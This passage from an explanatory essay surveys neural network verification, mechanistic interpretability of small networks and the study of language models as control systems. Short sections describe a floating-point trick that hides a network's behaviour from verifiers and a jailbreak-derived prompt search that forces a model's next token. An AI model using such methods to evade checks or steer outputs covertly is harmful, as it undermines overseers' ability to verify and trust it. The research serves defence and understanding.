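y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(a + b), with a and b between −1 and 1

The method that needs the least computation tracks the range of each number through the network. Both a − b and a + b lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too cautious, because the method does not account for both units receiving the same b. The first unit reaches 2 only if b = −1 and the second only if b = 1, so they cannot both reach 2 at once.

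The exact method considers each combination of on and off separately:

- Both units on: y = (a − b) + (a + b) = 2a, which is at most 2.
- Only the first on: y = a − b, which is at most 2.
- Only the second on: y = a + b, which is at most 2.
- Both off: y = 0.

So y never exceeds 2, and it equals 2 when a = 1 and b = 0. Within each case, the network is a linear formula and linear inequalities define the permitted inputs. Finding the largest y is then a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly even with thousands of variables. The difficulty is that a network with n units can have 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network.

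Verifiers avoid most of these cases by using better bounds. For a sum z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line z/2 + 1. Adding the lines for the two units gives

y ≤ (a − b)/2 + 1 + (a + b)/2 + 1 = a + 2

and therefore y ≤ 3. The b has cancelled, because the lines preserve some of the connection between the units that the ranges lose. If someone only needs to know that y stays below 3.5, the proof is finished without any splitting. If the limit is 2.5, the verifier has to split the problem and try again on each part, a procedure known as branch and bound.

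It can split the inputs instead of the units. Suppose b lies in a strip of width w, from c to c + w. Then a − b is at most 1 − c and a + b is at most 1 + c + w, so simple ranges give y ≤ 2 + w. Using twenty strips of width 0.1 proves that y is at most 2.1. Twenty strips for each of ACAS Xu's five inputs would make 3.2 million boxes, which is manageable. A photograph with thousands of inputs would need far too many boxes to check.

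A verifier is sound if everything it declares true is true, and complete if it can also prove every true statement. A verifier that uses only ranges is sound but incomplete, because it could not prove y ≤ 2. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness to save time, so they may answer "unknown".

### Reluplex

Reluplex was the first verifier that could handle the ACAS Xu networks. In the paper of the same name, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) also proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means a computer can quickly check a proposed violation by running the network on it, but a fast method for finding a violation whenever one exists would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

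The proof translates one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three variables to be true or false as stated, and the task is to find values that satisfy every clause. Katz and colleagues represent true as 1 and false as 0. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the three terms of a clause, the network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

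which is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if none is. For "not x" the network uses 1 − x. It then adds up the results for all the clauses, and the sum equals the number of clauses exactly when the formula is satisfied. Extra units keep each input close to 0 or 1. Anyone who could quickly decide whether the network's output can reach that sum could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear programming. It represents each unit by two variables, one for the ReLU's input and one for its output, and at first allows values that violate the ReLU relation. It then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a unit only after repairing that unit five times. Each split tightens the limits on other units, and splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest. The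 deepest search reached 69 nested splits, far fewer than one for each of the 300 units.

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks ought to have and looked for an input that would violate each. Their results were:

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (low scores are good in these networks) | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
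| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
| 4. The same if the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. If the intruder is near and coming from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
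| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. Advice is consistent in other set regions | 3 | Proved | 83 hours |

The violation of property 8 was a real fault. Reluplex produced an input for which the network's advice differed from the table's, confirming a discrepancy also seen in simulations. Katz and colleagues planned to correct the fault by retraining the network, whereas an error in the table could have been corrected by changing the entry.

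The violations of property 2 were due to a fault in the property. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice, so if the last advice was to turn, they may rank another turn higher even when the intruder is far away. The developers decided this was acceptable. A verifier can therefore help people find out what they want from a system as well as what the system does.

The properties that Reluplex proved are also narrow. Property 3 applies only when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and both aircraft are flying fast. None of the ten properties guarantees that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, since that depends on how both aircraft move over many rounds of advice. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* mentions later proofs of this stronger kind for HCAS and VCAS, open-source systems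 modelled on ACAS X.

### Verification in 2026

Problems that took Reluplex days can now be solved in less than two minutes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition for tools like Reluplex. The organisers set 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. The problems covered the same ten properties, with the first four applied to all 45 networks. Three tools solved every problem, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a violation in 47.

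The competition's main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 by combining linear bounds, like those in the example above, with branch and bound on graphics processors. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108. Its developers had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write it over two months.

The networks ranged from a few hundred weights to 138 million. Size alone is a poor measure of difficulty, because a large network can be easy to verify over a tiny range of inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for the largest network, an image classifier. These problems allowed anything from a change to a single pixel to slight changes in all 150,528 input values. But α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of 60 problems that were chosen to be hard and involved classifiers with far fewer weights.

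Most of the image problems concern local robustness, meaning that no sufficiently small change to a particular picture alters the network's answer. Even for networks trained to be robust in this way, there is often no proof that they are. One classifier used in the hard problems labels 83.5% of its test pictures correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66% that the label stays correct when every pixel may change by up to 2/255 of its range.

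Other problems were closer to the specifications of ordinary software. Some required that the predicted remaining life of an aircraft part stay within a given range, that a larger input never produce a smaller output, or that a network controlling a small drone keep it stable. The tools also had to show that a network's plan for the flow of electricity through a grid comes close enough to respecting the limits of the lines and generators.

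The verifiers contain errors. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, and one from α,β-CROWN. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. For seL4, by contrast, a separate program checked every step of the proof. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require network verifiers to produce proofs that others can check.

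Language models are much harder to check exhaustively. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so a method that treats the model as a black box cannot check them all. GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights, has a vocabulary of 50,257 word fragments, so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible inputs just eight fragments long.

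*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers a narrower property of GPT-2, which is whether its next word fragment stays the same when the numbers representing a text change very slightly. For one small size of change, the method concluded that it would for 40% of 50 samples. These results are not quite proofs, because the method relies on an estimate of the error multiplied by a safety factor of 2. A factor of 1.5 had produced some wrong answers, and raising it to 2 removed them.

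### Proofs about real numbers and computers that round

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that calculates with exact real numbers. The network on the aircraft uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. In single precision, a common format with 24 significant binary digits, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because rounding the first sum removes the 1. Subtracting first gives 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order from run to run, so the same network can give slightly different results for the same input.

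The differences are usually tiny, but an attacker can exploit them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that use such sums to detect the precision or the order of operations on the machine running them. On the chosen kind of machine, a hidden part of the network switches on and changes its answers. In exact arithmetic that part stays off, so a correct proof about the exact network can fail to cover the deployed one's behaviour. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Using more digits in the verifier would not help, because it would still not be analysing the network as deployed.

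This attack is less of a concern for an honest developer, but ordinary rounding is still a problem. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), rounding discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that network verifiers produce. The paper's preferred approach is to write out the network's exact operations as a program, usually in C, and verify that program. This approach uses the methods of software verification and relies on assumptions about compilers and hardware like those behind the seL4 proof.

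The competition's organisers have only partly solved this problem so far. They run each proposed counterexample through one fixed version of a standard program. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, they do not penalise the tool that proposed the counterexample, but they do not count the counterexample as evidence against a tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that cases very close to a limit may still give different results on another machine.

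### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026 there seemed to be a strong theoretical reason why verification must sometimes take exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that, in the worst case, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Katz and colleagues translate a 3-SAT formula into a network whose number of units is roughly proportional to the number of variables and clauses. A verifier that always took less than exponential time in the number of units would therefore have contradicted the hypothesis.

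OpenAI and Anthropic then each refuted it. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) gives the new running time for n variables, and a number of clauses proportional to n, as 2^O(n/√log n), where O stands for an unknown constant factor. The exponent now grows slightly more slowly than n, so the old argument about verifiers no longer works.

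Verification is still NP-complete, since the proof doesn't depend on the hypothesis. A weaker assumption may also replace the hypothesis. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2 to the power of n¹⁻ᵉ for any fixed e above zero. If that is true, the worst case for verifiers remains nearly as bad as before.

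The new algorithms don't make verifiers faster either. They help with other problems only if translating those problems into 3-SAT doesn't add too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples in which the natural translation turns n choices into about n log n variables, enough to cancel the speedup.

Strassle's general theorem covers network verification, because it applies to every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in t steps. But its bound depends on t, and checking a single input to an ACAS Xu network involves all 13,305 weights. Even if the unknown constant were 1, the exponent would be in the thousands, while trying every on-off combination of the network's units has an exponent of only 300. For 3-SAT, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this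 type give no gain below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, a number with more than 1,800 digits. The refutation doesn't affect the success of today's verifiers, which work because practical problems are easier than the worst case.

### Why verification works here

ACAS Xu suits verification partly because each network has only five inputs, so a verifier can divide the whole range of situations into boxes. People can also say what the right output is, because they have the table, which gives an answer for 120 million situations, and rules such as property 3 that a pilot could understand. A language model has no such table or rules. The weights of the ACAS Xu networks also stay fixed after training, so a proof about them stays valid.

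Because these conditions do not include legibility, people can have a guarantee about a trained system without being able to read it. Katz and colleagues considered large networks impossible for people to reason about by hand, and their proofs do not show how the network arrives at its advice. Some proofs do rely on understanding a network's algorithm, but only for very small networks. People still have to know which guarantee to ask for, and the mistake in property 2 shows that this can be hard even for a system with five inputs.

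### Approving systems that change

Julian and colleagues wrote in 2018 that using neural networks in certified, safety-critical aircraft equipment would be unprecedented. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is now preparing rules for such equipment, and published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The proposal covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them, including those trained with or without labelled examples, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, present the work as a response to the EU's AI Act.

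In a 2026 paper on its approach, EASA asks for evidence that a system performs its function safely within a declared operational domain, the conditions its makers designed it for. The evidence includes verification, robustness tests, performance monitoring and configuration control (tracking which version is in use and managing every change to it). A network with frozen weights can meet these demands in much the same way as other software. Learning in operation is much harder to reconcile with them, because a network that adjusted its weights during a flight would no longer be the version the evidence covers. Its maker would need some way to show that each new version is safe before the aircraft relies on it.

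The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for medical devices that change after approval, set out in its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). For example, a manufacturer might state in its plan that it will retrain its X-ray-reading network on images from new types of scanner, and release the new version only if it reaches a stated accuracy on a fixed set of tests.

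If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan covers without applying again for each one. The guidance also sets out which modifications still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

Such plans allow the weights to change but fix in advance the kinds of change and the tests they must pass. A manufacturer can then improve a device whose purpose stays the same. Such plans are of little use for an open-ended system, because nobody could describe its most valuable changes when the regulator approves the plan.

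## Small networks whose learned algorithm has been worked out

Researchers have worked out how a few small networks produce their outputs, which goes beyond proving facts about those outputs. They call this work mechanistic interpretability. Its best-known example is a network that adds two numbers modulo 113, meaning it gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For 100 and 50, it should output 37.

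Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to do this. Its single attention layer carries information from the two numbers to the position where the answer appears, and a layer of 512 ReLU units, or neurons, then processes it. The network has about 227,000 weights, 17 times as many as one of the ACAS Xu networks. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs began to rise, eventually reaching nearly 100%.

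### Addition by rotation

The network adds by turning numbers into angles. A clock face shows the idea with 12 in place of 113. Each number n becomes an angle of 30n degrees, which the network represents by its cosine and sine. To add 7 and 8, it starts from these values:

7: angle A = 210°, cosine −0.87, sine −0.5

8: angle B = 240°, cosine −0.5, sine −0.87

Two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

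cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which is the position of 3 on the clock. This is correct, because 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3.

The network has to give every possible answer c a score, and the highest score wins. If C is the angle for c, the score is

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

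For any given c, cos C and sin C are fixed numbers, so the network can store them as ordinary weights. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, which is opposite 3 on the clock, scores −1.

With 113 positions on the circle, the runner-up would score 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. The network widens the gap by repeating the calculation at several frequencies. Suppose the calculation on the clock is repeated with each number counting for 150° instead of 30°. The answer 3 again scores 1, but 2 and 4 now score −0.87. Adding the two sets of scores gives 3 a total of 2 and every other answer at most 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies, at which the numbers go round the circle 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times.

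Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm with Fourier transforms, which rewrite a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Nobody could see it by reading the weights directly. As with the cart's mixed variables, the difficulty was choosing the right coordinates.

### Removing and replacing parts

Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the network, because an explanation can fit the weights and still be wrong about what matters. They tracked the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while deleting any other single frequency did no harm. Deleting every frequency except those five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was apparently noise that made the answers slightly worse.

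They also replaced parts of the network with formulas. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's output. Replacing all 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. They left the other 79 neurons as they were, so the explanation is incomplete at the level of single neurons.

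Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier stages of training. The network gradually came to rely on the five frequencies between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while its performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. Performance then improved suddenly as training removed the memorised answers. Anyone who had only tested the network's behaviour would have missed the change until it was nearly complete. However, the researchers needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track, and they could not predict when the improvement would come.

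### Disputes over the explanation

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons' outputs contain the cosine and sine of the combined angle, but not how a layer of ReLU units produces them. The paper's explanation, for a closely related network, is that the neurons perform numerical integration. Each neuron contributes a thin rectangle to the area under a curve, and the total area is the quantity used in the next step.

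In 2023, Zhong and colleagues found that some training settings produce a "pizza" network instead of the "clock" described above, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025). A pizza network averages the two points on the circle. For 7 and 8 on the clock face, the average lies in the direction of 225°, and doubling that gives 450°, which is 90° again. This works poorly for two numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their average is close to the centre and barely has a direction. One network can contain both mechanisms.

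McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are versions of a single algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, a number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13 can only be 10. A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, so each neuron instead responds to a group of answers that lie close together at its frequency, and the overlap between groups picks out the right one. Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained fit this well. Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is.

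Some explanations have been wrong. One paper proposed that networks trained to combine permutations, or reorderings of a list, use a generalised form of rotation. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues examined networks trained under identical conditions and found a different mechanism. A network's accuracy doesn't show which mechanism it uses. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small networks that all reach 100% accuracy on the same task. The smallest set of components carrying the relevant information has two members in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

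### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

One stricter test of an explanation is whether it saves work in proving how well the network performs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks had the same design but started training from different random weights, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

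They all work in much the same way. The attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller, and the network copies the number that gets the most. For the input 5, 20, 22 and 9, the number 20 gets about a twelfth as much attention as 22, and the smaller numbers get almost none. So 22 gets about 92% of the total, and the network outputs it.

The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. Knowing the mechanism makes it possible to check fewer. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference, and the attention layer outputs a weighted average. Suppose the largest number and the last number are fixed. If the network is right when the other places all hold one smaller number, and also right when they all hold another, it is right when they hold a mixture of the two. The proof therefore only needs to check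 inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues bounded parts of the calculation separately and assumed the worst case for whatever their explanation left out. As with the ranges in the two-unit example, the bounds become loose when two parts share a quantity. Moving the average of one part into the other before bounding them recovers some of the loss. For example, suppose the parts are −y and y + z, with y between 0 and 10 and z between −0.1 and 0.1. Their separate minimums add up to −10.1. The average of the second part is y, and moving it into the first cancels the −y and leaves only z, so the sum is at least −0.1.

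The table gives averages over the 151 networks for five of the 102 proof strategies they tried.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Bound parts separately, with the averaging trick | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same without the trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
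| Use the cheapest approximations for two parts of the network | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

A little understanding of the network made the proof about 4 million times shorter and lowered its guarantee by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowered the guarantee by another 25 points. Among proofs of equal length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks whose attention followed the simple rule more exactly, so it gives some measure of how accurate an explanation is.

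The main obstacle is the error left over from approximation. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of four matrices separately, the worst-case combined error was far larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't add up. If so, the problem will get worse in networks with many layers.

Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that a more detailed explanation of networks trained on group operations gives a better bound for the same length of proof, according to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026). The 2026 paper also outlines a way to generate proofs automatically with a crosscoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of many layers as combinations of simpler features. On a story-writing model with 33 million weights, this method gives useful bounds for single layers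 but not for the whole model.

Another approach gives up worst-case guarantees and estimates typical performance from the weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this with less computation than running the network on random inputs, but only for networks that still have their random starting weights.

### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

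The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, applies a much stricter standard of understanding than Nanda and colleagues did. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand one network with 32 weights, but they have not managed to understand one with 432 despite substantial effort.

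In ARC's view, explaining a network means deducing its accuracy from its weights. The network is fully understood only if the explanation does not rest on too many coincidences. ARC measures these coincidences in bits, roughly the number of yes-or-no facts about the weights that someone has to look up, and compares the total with the amount of selection that training performed.

The smallest network ARC discusses has 10 weights and finds the position of the second-largest of two numbers, x₀ and x₁, which is the smaller one. ARC's explanation uses about 40 bits, 22 of them to check that two pairs of coefficients match to within one part in 2,048. From that mismatch ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. In a version with weights ARC chose by hand, one neuron computes x₁ − x₀ when that is positive, the other computes x₀ − x₁ when that is positive,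 and the network never makes a mistake.

The network with 432 weights does the same task for ten numbers, with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. One, for example, holds the largest of the numbers that came before the most recent one. Most of the other 11 have too many connections to separate in this way. The same idea was enough to build a 99% accurate network by hand, though that network needs 22 neurons. Understanding an algorithm well enough to program it is evidently easier than accounting for every weight in a trained network that does something similar.

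### Training with mostly zero weights

Networks can be trained in ways that make them easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest networks, only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

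To measure the effect of sparsity, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they froze as many parts of the network as possible at their average values while keeping performance above a fixed level. The parts left unfrozen formed the circuit for that task. Circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense networks that predicted code equally well.

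The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and 9 connections. An early layer produces two signals at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, while the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

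Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and a high average indicates a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues predicted that in a very long list the other text would dilute the average, so the network would close a nested list with only one bracket. The full network made this mistake, and so did dense networks of similar ability. This is better evidence than a good fit to known behaviour, because the explanation led them to an error they had not been looking for.

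Gao and colleagues studied only three circuits closely, chose ones that looked simple, and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. Sparse networks are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of comparable ability, both in training and in use. At a fixed size, making a network sparser reduces its ability. Making it larger improves the trade-off between ability and readability, but Gao and colleagues have had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect such networks ever to match frontier models, the most capable of their time.

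Researchers have also begun to use sparse networks to study dense ones. They train a sparse network together with components that translate between its activations and those of a dense network. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into a small dense network's activations, the dense network became much more likely to choose the other mark.

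Most of the non-zero weights in a sparse network are still unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write a short rule for when a given weight matters. They tested each rule on text that the language model had not seen. A weight passed if deleting it everywhere except where the rule applied preserved at least 75% of its effect, and deleting it only where the rule applied preserved at most 25%. About 15% of the non-zero weights in the OpenAI network reliably passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small dense language model.

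### Frontier models in late 2026

Researchers can explain parts of what much larger models do. Anthropic has trained its model Claude to translate its own activations into ordinary text, and has found internal representations of intermediate results that don't appear in the output. Auditors use such tools to look for hidden aims. But a fluent translation can be wrong, and nobody has checked one of these models weight by weight.

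*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* traces early optimism about complete explanations to 2023, when researchers found that combinations of neurons in a 512-neuron model matched recognisable concepts. In real language models, many such features turned out to be vaguer than they had seemed. In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct uses. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason was that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes tools for inspecting activations more urgent.

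Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire is more optimistic, and argued in October 2026 that networks are "already clean". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, he treated each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and estimated that about 90% of them have one main function. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that another 7% or so have two related functions and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, his team at OpenAI had judged only about 2% of neurons readable, but *I Can See Everything* warns that the two figures are not comparable. Neel Nanda, lead author of the modular addition study, objected that Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose. Dean Ball's essay *The Beauty of Something Grown* welcomes the finding but still considers interpretability very far from solved.

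Even if the 90% is right, it is a share of neurons, not of behaviour. Knowing what each part measures does not explain a particular output, as was also true of the coefficients in Samuel's checkers program. There seems to be no estimate of how much of a frontier model's behaviour anyone can explain from its weights. *Interactions between crosscoder features* gives a rough equivalent for the story-writing model with 33 million weights. The features recovered more than 90% of the first layer's contribution to performance, but only 13% of the last layer's.

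### Whether capable systems have to be obscure

Trained networks may be hard to read for reasons other than training. In a 2022 essay, John Wentworth argued that deep learning systems are no less interpretable than systems built from logic or probability. Much of the latter's apparent clarity comes from the names people give their parts, and naming a node "cat" does not make it represent cats. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn suggested in 2023 that giant matrices may even be the best option available.

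Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes a dilemma in building AI that people can understand. A capable system has to know a vast number of facts, such as that tyres are usually black except when they are muddy. If people write all of these facts into the source code, it becomes too long and complicated to follow. If a learning algorithm acquires them, the algorithm may be simple and readable, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, and GPT-3 itself is hard to understand. Replacing a model's matrices with a causal diagram would not help if the diagram had billions of unlabelled arrows.

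Cole Wyeth's 2025 essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* argues that transparent learners are under pressure to become opaque. Samuel's program is an example, because its readable list of features limited how well it could play. A version that invented its own features might have played better, but those features would not have had names.

The other side replies that engineers secure complex systems by restricting how they build them, not by inspecting what an unrestricted process produces. For example, a learning algorithm could store each concept in a known format, so that people could find any one of a billion concepts without reading them all. It might also be enough for a system's goals to be readable, even if its knowledge of the world stays obscure. Today's language models mix goals and knowledge in the same weights.

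A theorem Shane Legg published in 2006 limits what any such design could achieve. It implies that a program that can learn to predict all sequences up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. But a complex program need not be hard to understand, just as people can still look things up in a long and complicated encyclopaedia.

The OpenAI experiment is the most direct evidence on this question. With the same kind of data and almost the same learning procedure, one restriction on the weights made the circuits 16 times smaller without making predictions worse. Much of what makes dense networks hard to understand is therefore avoidable. But the restricted networks need more computation, which supports Wyeth's view, since a developer who wants the most capable system for a given budget will choose a dense one.

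On small tasks, programs written by people are clearly easier to read than trained networks. A programmer can write addition modulo 113 in one line, and ARC's hand-built networks are clearer and more accurate than the trained ones. But people already knew how to program these tasks. Wentworth and 1a3orn's claim is about systems that know about tyres and many other things. To test it, someone would have to build a system by hand that could match at least a modest language model.

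## Language models tested as control systems

People steer language models by typing instructions, though nobody can explain even a modest model weight by weight. Control theory offers a way to measure how well this steering works. Kalman's rank tests for controllability and observability do not apply, because a language model is nonlinear and has no fixed matrices A, B and C. Researchers have had to prove weaker statements or estimate the answers by sampling.

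### A conversation as a control system

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or word fragments, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The text so far is therefore the system's state, and the prompt is the input. The output is whatever property of the reply someone chooses to measure, such as its first token, length or formality.

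*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) describes how a language model differs from the systems that control engineers usually study. A cart's state always consists of two numbers, but a language model's state is the conversation so far, which gets longer at every step. The user and the model both add to that state, and each new token comes from one or the other. A user could "reach" any output by typing it, so the paper excludes that trivial solution.

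The reachable set of a starting text contains every output that some permitted prompt can produce from it. The controllable set contains the outputs that are reachable from every starting text. Suppose a user wants replies of one to four words, and the only starting texts are a friendly greeting and a page of a legal contract. After the greeting, prompts can produce replies of one, two or three words. After the contract, they can produce replies of two, three or four words. Only the lengths two and three are in the controllable set. The model is fully controllable if the controllable set includes every output the user might want.

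These definitions work for other inputs too. Nosrati and colleagues also discuss editing a model's parameters and changing its activations while it runs.

### Forcing the next token

*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023), an early theoretical study, examined whether prompts can steer a chatbot into any state. A bot that samples tokens according to their probabilities could in principle produce any text, but for most texts the chance is practically zero. The study therefore considered only meaningful text, defined as text that someone could assemble from pieces found on the internet, and treated all sentences that the model classifies alike as having the same meaning.

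The proof by Soatto and colleagues needs a strong condition. Suppose the user and the bot take turns adding one token. The user can control the bot's tokens if, whatever the rest of the text is, changing one of the user's tokens can make the bot's next token anything in the vocabulary, and each change gives a different result. Ordinary text does not meet this condition, because many changes to a sentence do not change the most likely next word. They instead postulate that a well-trained model links meanings almost one to one. Their conclusion that the model is controllable in the space of meanings depends on this postulate.

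Bhargava and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 40 billion weights. For each fragment of Wikipedia text, they chose a target for the next token. A program then searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed before the fragment, made the target the model's most likely next token. For the longer prompts, they used a search method that other researchers had developed for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce text its developer trained it to refuse.

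When the target was the token that actually came next in Wikipedia, the search succeeded at least 97% of the time for every model. When the target was one of the 75 tokens a model ranked most likely, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. When the targets were spread evenly across the whole ranking, it succeeded for only 46% of them with Falcon-7b. These figures are minimums, because a suitable prompt may exist even when the search fails to find one.

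Among the target tokens the search reached, a token's original rank made almost no difference to the prompt length needed. A prompt of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. A developer therefore cannot assume that an output is unreachable just because the model normally gives it a tiny probability.

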